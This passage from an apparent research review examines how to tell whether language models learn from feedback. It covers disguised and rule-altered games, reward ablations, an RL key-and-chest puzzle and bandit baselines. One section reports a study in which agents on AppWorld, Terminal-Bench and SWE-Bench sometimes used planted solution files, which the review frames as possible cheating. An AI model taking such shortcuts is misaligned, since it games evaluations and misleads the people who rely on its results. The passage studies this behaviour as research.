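If *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the lengths of the shortest possible programs, almost every pair passes. The combined program can solve either game, so it cannot be shorter than either of the other two programs, and the test rejects a pair only if all three lengths are equal. The designers' programs were presumably not the shortest possible, so the test probably rejected more pairs in practice.

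Even a stricter threshold would not rule out memorisation, because the test compares the benchmark's games only with each other. It would have to compare them with a model's training data, which outsiders usually cannot do.

### Disguised games

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can test for memorisation by changing a familiar game. The simplest change is to rename or permute the actions. If the key that used to move left now moves up, a memorised sequence of key presses will fail. But a model may still recognise the game from its structure and adapt what it knows to the new controls.

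Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this by disguising tic-tac-toe. In one disguise, two players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 30 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30. Six small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The researchers counted how often a model chose a move that a perfect player might make, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also counted how many summaries of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

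| Model | Optimal moves, ordinary version | Optimal moves, numbers version | Summaries naming tic-tac-toe, numbers version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% |

The other three models played the numbers version at least as well as the ordinary one. Of the three models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe least often and played best, so its good play probably did not depend on recognising the game. However, it may have recognised the game more often than it named it.

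Rada and Lisý tried a milder disguise that only removed the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still named tic-tac-toe in 99.8% of summaries. Rada and Lisý conclude that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning rules from feedback, because the prompt stated the rules of every version.

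Chess, unlike tic-tac-toe, is too large to work out from scratch. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models chose worse moves, and more illegal ones, as positions moved further from standard play. The worse moves could mean only that unusual positions are harder. The illegal moves are stronger evidence of memorisation, because a bishop moves the same way in every position. A model that had fully learned the rules would have little reason to break them more often in unusual positions.

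### Changed rules

Changing the rules is a stronger test than renaming the actions, because a model that recognises the game will then start from the wrong rules. Li and colleagues designed games that do this, such as one in which stealing lunch leads to promotion. But these games have no ordinary versions for comparison, such as one in which hard work leads to promotion, so their scores do not show how much the usual expectations would have helped.

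Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from scientific laws in *SciGame*. In one version of each task, a simulator follows the real law, and in the other it follows an altered law, for example with a different exponent or an extra interaction between two quantities. The variables, units and permitted experiments are the same in both. Twenty of the laws are classics from the history of science. Another 24 come from papers that appeared between April and September 2026, chosen to postdate the models' stated knowledge cutoffs.

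The model has to write a formula that predicts the results of experiments it has not seen. Depending on the condition, it gets no observations, a fixed set of observations (four in the main results), or the results of experiments it chooses. A prediction score of 1 means perfect predictions, and the score falls towards 0 as errors grow.

The run without observations measures prior knowledge directly. On the classic laws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.656 before seeing any data. It also did better than one might expect on the recent laws:

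| GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction score | No observations | Four observations | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent laws, real | 0.302 | 0.752 | 0.925 |
| Recent laws, altered | 0.087 | 0.480 | 0.792 |

The model had presumably not read the recent papers, although the training cutoffs are the companies' own claims and could be wrong. It still had an advantage on the real laws, probably because it knew what physics formulas tend to look like. Using recent papers does not remove that general knowledge.

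The table also shows substantial learning. When Sol chose its own experiments, its score rose by 0.62 on the real laws and 0.71 on the altered ones. Its final score was lower on the altered laws because it started lower, so that score isn't evidence that it learned less from the data. Other models did much worse when they had to choose the experiments themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, scored 0.426 on the altered recent laws with four observations and only 0.060 with its own experiments.

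Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter measure by counting how often a model found the exact formula. With four observations, Sol found it for 65.0% of the real classic laws, but neither Sol nor any of the other eight models found it for an altered one. The strongest models often fitted the data with polynomials, which can come close to a law without matching it. A model can therefore make fairly accurate predictions with the wrong formula, so these figures alone don't show that the models ignored the evidence and relied on textbook formulas.

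Changed rules can become familiar too. SciGame draws its alterations from a limited set, which a developer could use to produce training tasks. Counterintuitive games have a similar weakness. If a model learns in training that puzzles often reverse expectations, it might steal the lunch on its first move and score well without learning anything from the game. An evaluator can guard against this by mixing ordinary and changed rules, so that a model cannot score well by always expecting a twist.

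### Is the disguised version simply harder?

A disguised game may be harder to read than the original, and a changed rule may be harder to apply. In either case, a model could score lower without having memorised anything.

Wording alone can have a sizeable effect. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games in which a model knows the rules and asks questions to find something hidden, such as a number or a path through a network. They rewrote these abstract games in everyday terms. For example, the points of a network might become patients who had been in contact. The underlying problem and the solution stayed the same.

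Success rates on the everyday versions of the games ranged from 2.0 percentage points higher to 8.1 points lower than on the abstract versions, depending on the model and difficulty level. Claude 4.5 lost between 0.8 and 3.8 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 3.0 and 6.5. Memorisation of the abstract games is unlikely to explain these drops, because the researchers had newly generated those games. The everyday versions were probably harder to follow, or led the models to make assumptions that the games did not support. Adding irrelevant text also reduced GPT-5.4's success rate, from 49.2% to 42.8%.

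A drop of five or even eight points in a disguised game is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. Evaluators should also count answers in the wrong format separately. In the games by Fan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 316 times because of wrongly formatted answers and only once because it ran out of turns. If a disguise makes format errors more common, the score will fall for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

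A better answer to the objection is to tell the model the new rules in words. If it then plays the changed game as well as the familiar one, it can evidently read the changed game and apply its rules. Any larger gap that appears when the rules are hidden must come from the need to discover them. This takes four runs, one for each combination of familiar or changed rules and hidden or stated rules. With *F* for the score on the familiar version and *C* for the score on the changed one, the quantity of interest is

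$$(F_{\text{hidden}} - C_{\text{hidden}}) - (F_{\text{stated}} - C_{\text{stated}})$$

SciGame includes something close to this control. In some runs, the model received both the real and the altered formula, combined through an unknown setting, and used its observations to work out which one applied. With four observations, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 98.3% of the real classic laws and 96.7% of the altered ones. Without the formulas, it succeeded on 65.0% and 0%. The gap between real and altered laws was therefore 1.6 points with the formulas and 65.0 points without them, a difference of 63.4 points. Difficulty in reading or writing the altered formulas accounts for very little of the 65.0-point gap.

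That 63-point gap shows how much already knowing a formula helps a model find it. It does not measure unwillingness to give up familiar laws, because four observations may be too few for even an excellent learner to identify an unusual formula, and some alterations make the formula more complicated. To find out whether a model also resists evidence, an experimenter has to look at how its beliefs change when an observation contradicts them.

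Telling a model the rules can also show that not knowing them was only part of its difficulty. Cui and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ten text games about cooking. It scored 18% with a minimal prompt and 28% when the prompt listed the command formats the game accepts and explained rules such as where cooking is possible. It still missed most of the points, so it must also have had trouble planning or keeping track of the game.

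### When prior knowledge should count

All these controls are meant to remove prior knowledge, but for many purposes that knowledge is an advantage. Someone who wants a database repaired does not care whether the agent learned the commands in training or worked them out during the task. An agent that rediscovered everything by trial and error would be slower and would break more things. Astra's ability to return to a half-remembered plan after a setback would also be useful in most jobs.

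Every learner needs some prior knowledge. Infinitely many formulas pass through any four data points, so a scientist who picks one needs some idea of which formulas are plausible. The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 also had a lifetime of experience with objects, and many had played video games, but it seems unreasonable to count that experience against them.

Prior knowledge is a problem when someone uses a score from a familiar environment to predict performance in an unfamiliar one. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the model's score before any feedback and its improvement afterwards, without having to remove everything the model already knows. By that measure, Sol's score of 0.656 on the classic laws was prior knowledge, and its rise from 0.087 to 0.792 on the altered recent laws was mostly learning.

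## What happens when feedback is altered, or contradicts what the model believes?

When the models in *Learn2Play Bench* improved with a record of earlier episodes, the feedback may have helped them, or they may simply have copied or revised old attempts. A *feedback ablation* distinguishes these explanations by removing, randomising or reversing the feedback while leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

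### How a feedback ablation works

The experimenter lets a model attempt a task several times, saves each trajectory with its reward, and makes four copies of this record. The first copy keeps the true rewards. The second reverses them, so that the best attempt has the lowest reward. The third has random rewards, and the fourth has none. The actions and their order are the same in every copy. The model then attempts the task again with each copy in its prompt, and once more with no record.

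Suppose the record in the button game comes from a skilled player who found the good button and mostly pressed it. Reversing the payouts turns every point into a blank and every blank into a point, so the good button now seems to pay 40% of the time and the others 60%. If the record is long enough to settle the matter, the chance that a player's next press really pays will depend on how that player chooses:

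| How the player chooses | True payouts | Reversed | Random or missing | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the payouts | 60% | 40% | 44% | 44% |
| Copies the most frequent button | 60% | 60% | 60% | 44% |
| Knows the good button from training | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three players look the same when the payouts are true. Reversing the payouts is the most informative change, because a player who relies on them should then do worse than one with no record. A player who benefits from the record whatever payouts it shows is using something else in it. If a player's score is the same in every column, the player may already know the answer, or the task may be so easy or so hard that no record could affect the score.

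### Gains that survive false rewards

Kwon and colleagues ran this experiment on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In the coding tasks, an attempt is one complete program and its reward is the share of tests it passes. In ScienceWorld, an attempt is a series of actions, and the reward measures progress towards the goal.

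In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B attempted 40 tasks from each set, building up a record over 50 attempts at each coding task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. With true rewards, the model scored clearly higher than it did without a record. With reversed rewards, it still scored well above its level without a record, though slightly lower than with true rewards on the coding tasks. With random or missing rewards, it scored about as well as with true ones.

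These comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. On MBPP+, the model's final score was 2.8 percentage points higher with true rewards than with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 points lower to 9.8 points higher. In ScienceWorld, the final score with true rewards was 0.8 points lower, and the interval ran from 9.4 points lower to 7.9 points higher. Scores there spanned about 80 points.

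The main experiment also has a confound. The model adds to its own record, so a false reward at the second attempt can change what it writes at the third, and the records then differ in more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a version with a fixed record of five attempts for each problem, where only the rewards differed between conditions. They tested six models on 30 problems from each coding set, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

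| Score with true rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No better than without a record | 213 (59.2%) |
| Better than without a record, but not better than with both random and reversed rewards | 133 (36.9%) |
| Better than in all three other conditions | 14 (3.9%) |

Only the 14 pairs in the last row count as sensitive to reward. No model had more than two of them on either set of problems.

To see what the models were using instead, the researchers measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a program from its record. They showed it ten earlier programs for a problem and had it write 500 new ones. It reproduced one of the ten 34.3% of the time when it saw them without rewards, compared with 16.3% when it didn't see them at all. The table shows how often it reproduced the worst and the best program in the record.

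| What the model saw | Repeats of the worst program | Repeats of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| No programs | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this program's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change goes in the direction the reward supports, so the rewards do influence the model, but less than the order of the record does. When the best program came last, the model repeated it 13.2% of the time. Labelling every program a failure, or telling the model not to imitate repeated failures, hardly reduced copying.

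Kwon and colleagues estimate that including a reward with a program, rather than no reward, has at most 14% of the effect of showing the program itself, measured by the probability the model then assigns to the program. The difference between a true reward and a reversed one is larger, about 27% for the worst program.

Damaging the programs did not seem to lower scores either. With an intact record, the mean score on MBPP+ was 0.245. It stayed between 0.242 and 0.251 when the researchers shuffled the lines, spliced programs together or inserted a random token that broke the syntax. It fell to 0.122 when the record contained programs for a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model imitates the form of a relevant attempt without depending on its content. However, this comparison has no run without a record, so the intact and damaged programs may both have helped little.

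### How far the result reaches

The count of 14 in 360 can't be used to measure how rarely rewards matter. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still beat both random and reversed ones at least a third of the time by luck. About 49 or more of the 147 pairs that improved on having no record would then count as reward-sensitive, but Kwon and colleagues found only 14. The most likely explanation is that ties were common, since the classification counts a tie as insensitivity. A model that passes every test with true rewards may well pass every test with false ones, and when scores are near the maximum, even a useful reward can't raise them much. In the main experiment, where the record grew, half of the improvements on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive.

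The experiment also provides little evidence about large reasoning models. The three open models have 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) are small or mid-sized. Kwon and colleagues ran ScienceWorld only on Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The ScienceWorld prompt asked for a single action with no explanation, and the 32-token limit left no room to reason. Without intermediate steps, it is hard to work out from a list of past episodes which action earned the points.

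In ScienceWorld, observations are feedback too. A record without rewards still contains what the environment returned after each action, such as a message that the stove is now on or that a command does not exist. A model could learn a great deal from those messages, so the ablation shows only that Qwen did not need the reward. To test whether Qwen learned from feedback at all, an experimenter would have to alter the messages as well. The coding tasks do not have this problem, because the reward is the only thing the environment returns.

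A model can also judge a short program without running it. If a record gives a plainly correct program a reward of zero, a competent programmer will suspect the reward, so a model that doesn't respond to reversed rewards may be showing good sense. In the button game, the model can't make this kind of judgement because only a button's payouts show whether it is good.

The way the feedback is written also matters. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with the words "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Reversing the words lowered performance, whereas reversing the numbers had made no detectable difference.

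### When the reward does matter

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar method in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave a model all its previous attempts with their rewards, and asked it alternately to try something completely different and to improve on its earlier attempts. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts. It solved 49% when the attempts were independent, with no record of earlier ones. GPT-4.1 generated the rewards itself by rating after each step whether 24 was still within reach.

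Performance fell when Song and colleagues removed the reward information, but their ablations changed more than that. In one, they set every reward to zero, which falsely marked all the model's attempts as equally worthless, including the promising ones. In another, they left out the rewards and also asked the model at every attempt for something completely different, so it was never instructed to build on earlier work. Either change could lower the score of a model that made little use of the true rewards. Song and colleagues did not try random or reversed rewards.

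Their better evidence comes from a task in which the model could not know the answer. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training cutoff and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version.

| Method | ROUGE-recall |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 independent attempts | 0.44 |
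| Revision using the model's own criticism (Self-Refine) | 0.45 |
| Revision using written reflections (Reflexion) | 0.46 |
| Record of attempts and rewards, 200 rounds | 0.59 |

The reward was the only source of information about the missing text, and the model that used it kept improving after the others had stopped. Some of the gain could come from length, because a longer abstract can contain more of the right words without being closer in meaning. A model that discovered that longer answers get higher rewards would still be learning from the reward, though in a less impressive way.

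The two papers' results are compatible if models use a reward mainly when it provides information they can't work out themselves. This would explain the results on the coding and abstracts tasks, but both papers also used ScienceWorld, and the results there need further explanation. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and printed each reward next to the action that earned it, so the model could see, for example, that focusing on the water earned 66 points. Kwon and colleagues used smaller models and gave only a total for each episode, so the model had to work out which actions had earned the points. Song and colleagues also reported the best score so far, which favours methods that try many different things. Running all five ablation conditions on the abstracts task with one model would show whether the information in the reward is what matters.

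Learning through weight updates raises a similar puzzle, because reinforcement learning sometimes improves a language model even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same outputs and random rewards, and the results differed. The gain must therefore depend partly on what the model has already learned, so a higher score after training with true rewards needs to be compared with the score from a random-reward run.

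### Learning too much from one failure

Sensitivity to feedback is not always a good sign. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance outcomes would mislead 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the 256 scenarios described a routine job, such as sending invoices, that could be done with either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A scripted agent then used the better tool once, and Nakayashiki set the outcome to either a success or a temporary error.

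One more result should barely change a model's estimate of a tool with a long record. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 89.7%. But many agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next, so Nakayashiki had each model do the same. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the latest result and one note, and chose a tool.

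When the better tool had just failed and the note gave the lesson from that failure, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they did so in 0.4% of cases, even though they saw the same failure in the same log. The lesson added no new evidence and only restated one chance failure as advice.

The effect was much larger when the log did not include a statement that failures were independent. In those scenarios, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had developed a fault, so not every switch was a mistake. The accident clearly affected the next decision in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, but the effect was small or absent in the three Claude and two GPT models. The instruction for writing lessons also contributed, because it called for recovery procedures after a failure. When the instruction was the same for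 both outcomes and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%.

A feedback ablation alone would have correctly shown that these models were sensitive to feedback. To decide whether they learned from it, an evaluator also needs to know how much they should have changed in response.

### The key and the chest

SciGame could not show whether its models resisted evidence, because nobody had worked out what they should have learned from four observations. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle in which this can be calculated exactly.

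A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. With a normal lock, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a small share of rooms, ν, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt returns only the word "nothing", so the player cannot tell from one failure with the key whether it jammed or the lock changed.

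After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

The numerator is the chance that the lock has changed, in which case the key always fails. The denominator adds the chance that the lock is normal and the key has failed *k* times by bad luck. The table gives the results for a lock that changes in 5% of rooms.

| Failures with the key | Belief that the lock has changed | Chance that the hammer works next | Chance that the key works next |
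|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 87% | 11% |

If the player has one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice when π is greater than 0.8 × (1 − π), or when π is above 0.8/1.8, about 44%. An ideal learner therefore tries the key twice and then switches. Trying the key again is the right move after one failure but a clear mistake after three, so a retry doesn't by itself show that a model is stubborn.

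Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games each. The player in those games was a script programmed with the rate at which locks change. It switched to the hammer with a probability equal to its belief. After two failures, for example, it switched 57% of the time. This hedging loses games, because a player who wants to win should always switch at that point.

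The trained models hedged in almost the same way. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only leaving the room in time, and measured the models' choices again.

| Situation | Correct belief that the lock has changed | Hammer chosen, before | Hammer chosen, after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of rooms, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Lock changes in 5% of rooms, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
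| Lock changes in 30% of rooms, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

This training moved the models towards the better choice in all three situations. One might have expected it to make them more stubborn, because the key worked in most of the games they won. The models were already learning about each lock from the failures in their context before this training, and the change to their weights altered what they did with that evidence. This also means that a model's choices can stop matching its beliefs for good reason, so an evaluator can't infer what a model believes from how often it switches.

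### Why rare correct actions disappear

The improvement depended on the models already trying the hammer sometimes. To make those attempts rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second scripted player that kept using the key until it had failed four times. When the training games showed the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

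This is because of how the algorithm, GRPO, works. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes attempts above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the probabilities don't change. So the model can learn from a changed lock to use the hammer only if at least one attempt in the group switches in time and wins.

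The researchers used the untrained model to calculate how many such groups a run could expect. If *q* is the chance that a single attempt switches and wins, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one winner with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. One run in ten learned to switch when that number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

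This explains why large groups did worse on the same number of attempts. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, locks change in 5% of problems, and *q* is 2% on those problems. With groups of 4, the run covers 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 have a changed lock, and about 99 of those 1,280 groups should contain a winner. With groups of 256, it covers only 400 problems, of which 20 have a changed lock, and nearly all 20 groups should contain a winner. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256.

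More training could teach a model to use an action that had seemed too rare to learn. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned to use it with four or eight times the usual number of attempts. This result almost exactly matched the prediction based on that count.

The puzzle had nine rules of this kind, each with a different obstacle and tool, and the model usually learned all of them or none. Out of 210 runs, it learned no rules in 138, all nine in 53, and some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something general like trying the other tool after a failure.

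The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. Lower learning rates, for instance, raised it. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and used a language of only 108 words. In a short test, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 switched tools after one failure less often when it associated the tool more firmly with the obstacle, as one would expect. But even for the strongest associations, it switched 74% of the time, although the prompt said that the right tool fails about 20% of the time. That looks more like overreacting to feedback than resisting it, unless the model believed that locks change very often. The researchers could not train OLMo-3 on whole games because it did not play them reliably enough.

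### An answer in plain sight

Some observations, unlike a failed key, are unambiguous. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three existing benchmarks and counted how often agents saw them and how often they used them. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates through typed commands, the researchers added a command documented in the help text as returning the full solution to the task. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real code), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder.

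| Share of runs in which the agent saw / used the solution | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% / 0.5% | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 100% / 0.3% | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% |
| Command A Reasoning, tuned on terminal tasks | 90.8% / 6.3% | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% |

The agents often needed the solutions they passed up. gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 40.5% of the original AppWorld tasks and on 43.1% when the solution was one command away.

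"Saw" means only that the text appeared in the agent's context. In AppWorld, the prompt required the agent to open the help text, so the high rates in the first column don't measure how well the agents explored. In one run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, then looked up the phone commands it needed.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents ignored the solutions, but the agents could have understood what they saw and declined to use it. Looking up the answer is cheating in most tests, and developers try to train models not to cheat. The prompts also told the agents to complete the task "all by yourself", although in context this meant without asking the user for help.

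To check, the researchers had GLM-4.7 classify what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. In the AppWorld runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but did not use it, it never mentioned the solution in 78.3%, mentioned it without planning to use it in 21.0%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 0.7%. However, the absence of a thought from an agent's trace is weak evidence that the thought played no part in its behavior.

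Changes in behaviour are more informative. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with low reasoning effort and 37% with high effort. If it had been declining on principle, more reasoning should not have increased use so much. The file's name made no difference. The model used the solution in 37.5% of runs when the file was called README.md, a name that gives an honest agent no reason to avoid it. When the model found the solution and the harness prompted it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%.

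These results favour inattention as the main cause on Terminal-Bench. The evidence for it is weaker on AppWorld, where the agents used the solution least. Extra reasoning effort did not help there, and the researchers tested other file names and the reminder only on the other benchmarks. The AppWorld agents may have declined to use the solution or, more simply, they may have been looking for a phone app and skipped everything else on the list.

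Training on similar tasks seemed to make the agents less attentive. Command A scored 44.2% on AppWorld after training on AppWorld's own practice tasks, compared with 34.5% after training on more varied terminal tasks. But it used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs after the AppWorld training, compared with 6.3% after the terminal training. A familiar routine can raise an agent's score while making it less likely to respond to anything unexpected.

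### When the environment changes

Planting a problem instead of an answer avoids the question of cheating, because an honest agent has no reason to disregard a problem such as a missing file. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that agents could already do and changed something that the successful approach relied on, such as where a resource was or how a tool behaved. The goal stayed the same, and the researchers checked that each changed task was still solvable. Success rates dropped substantially, and the agents often saw evidence of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their approach. This supports the view that agents can overlook what they observe, though some of the drop may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder.

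Agents also miss some kinds of change more often than others. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) altered the rules partway through its tasks, either by replacing the factors that affected the outcome or by reversing the direction of a factor's effect. Agents identified the replacements but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, while the opposite happened in 4.1%. Agents may find it harder to revise their beliefs about a familiar factor than to notice a new one. But a reversal is also harder to identify, because the agent must get the direction right both before and after the change.

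Models correct many of their mistakes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs by language models on ARC-AGI-3 and counted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked. The models later corrected 451 of them, or 76%, and won despite the other 142. People made far fewer such errors, 15 in 144 runs, and corrected 11. The models' correction rate is probably lower across all runs, because the sample includes only successful ones and a model that never gives up a wrong theory is less likely to succeed.

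## Which baselines should the score be compared with?

A model that scores 50 points in 100 presses of the button game does better than a player who presses at random and worse than one who knows the good button. The evaluator can also compare its score with those of other players, and each comparison tests a different explanation of the score.

| Player | Average points in 100 presses | What the comparison tests |
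|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | 0 | Whether acting helped at all |
| Random baseline | 44 | Whether the model chose better than chance |
| The same model without feedback | 40 to 60 | How much of the score came from prior knowledge |
| A simple learning algorithm (UCB) | About 51 (median) | Whether the model learns better than a few lines of code |
| Ideal learner | About 53 | How much useful information the model missed |
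| Full-information oracle | 60 | How much the hidden rule is worth |

Without feedback, the model earns 60 points if it always presses the good button, 44 if it presses all the buttons equally often, and 40 if it always presses a wrong one.

Random play is usually easy to beat. In *RuleSmith* (2026), a model with about two billion parameters won every strategy game against a player that chose legal actions at random, although the model's prompt included strategy advice.

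### Normalised scores and regret

A normalised score places an agent between random play and perfect play:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}}$$

In the button game, random play earns 0.44 points per press and the oracle earns 0.60. An agent that earns 0.50 therefore scores 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%. An agent stuck on a bad button earns 0.40 and scores −25%.

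Researchers who study games like this one, which they call multi-armed bandits, more often report *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses the usual definition, which amounts to adding up the average loss at each press:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of presses, μ* is the best button's payout rate, μ with the subscript *a*ₜ is the payout rate of the button the agent chose at press *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over many games. Over 100 presses, random play has a regret of 16 points, the agent that earns 0.50 has 10, and the agent stuck on a bad button has 20. Dividing an agent's regret by that of random play and subtracting the result from 1 gives the normalised score again, which is 1 − 10/16 = 37.5% for the agent that earns 0.50.

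When the evaluator knows the true payout rates, regret depends only on which buttons the agent pressed, so a lucky point from a bad button does not lower it.

### Why the best learner falls short of the oracle

The ideal learner in the button game knows that one button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, but not which button is the better one. Each reward multiplies the odds that a button is the better one, relative to any other button, by 1.5, and each blank divides them by 1.5. The best choice is therefore the button with the largest surplus of rewards over blanks. The ideal learner stays with its first button until the blanks outnumber the rewards, then moves to an untried one.

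This player spends about 37 of its 100 presses on bad buttons. It averages 52.6 points, a normalised score of 54%, and no player that starts without the answer can average more. In a game of two presses, it would average 0.444 points per press, a normalised score of 2.5%. In a game of 1,000 presses, its normalised score would be about 94%. A normalised score of 50% could therefore be close to the best possible in a 100-press game but poor in a 1,000-press game.

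A learner that doesn't know the payout rates in advance has a harder task. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites a classic result that the total expected loss, or regret, of any bandit algorithm eventually grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of presses. For the learner that knows the rates are 60% and 40%, this loss never exceeds 10 points, however long the game lasts. So an evaluator who uses an ideal learner as a baseline has to state what that learner knows at the start.

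If a model's average stays above the ideal learner's over many games, the model must be using something besides the payouts. Suppose an evaluator runs ten games, choosing the good button afresh each time, and the model presses it first in all ten. A player who didn't know the answer would do this about once in 10 million attempts. A model that matches the oracle from the first press already knows which button is good, so its score doesn't show that it learned from the payouts.

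Even the names of the options can supply such knowledge. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested models on bandit games with helpful or misleading names. With five options and helpful names, Qwen3-32B had a normalised regret of 0.06 at turn 9, where 0 is perfect play, and had tried only 1.1 options on average. With misleading names, it again tried 1.1 options, but its regret was 0.97. The second result suggests that the model hardly used the payouts, so its low regret with helpful names is weak evidence of learning.

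This problem also affects rankings of models, though less severely. On the text games by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) of 11 models in the same harness and gained 23.0 points between its early and late episodes. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but gained 25.2 points. The difference in gains is small, and a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve, so these figures don't show which of the two learns better.

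### Simple algorithms as opponents

An ideal learner is often too hard to compute, but a simple learning algorithm such as *Thompson sampling* is easy to run. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the steps. The algorithm counts the payouts *S* and blanks *F* of each button. Before each press, it draws a random number for every button from the distribution Beta(*S* + 1, *F* + 1) and presses the button with the highest number. For an untried button, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. As a button is pressed more often, its numbers cluster around its observed payout rate, so the algorithm gradually explores less.

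The algorithm's regret over *T* presses of *K* buttons is at most a constant times √(*KT* ln *T*). For 100 presses of five buttons, the square root is about 48, but even the worst player can lose only 20 points. The bound is no help at this scale, so an evaluator has to run the algorithm on the same games as the model.

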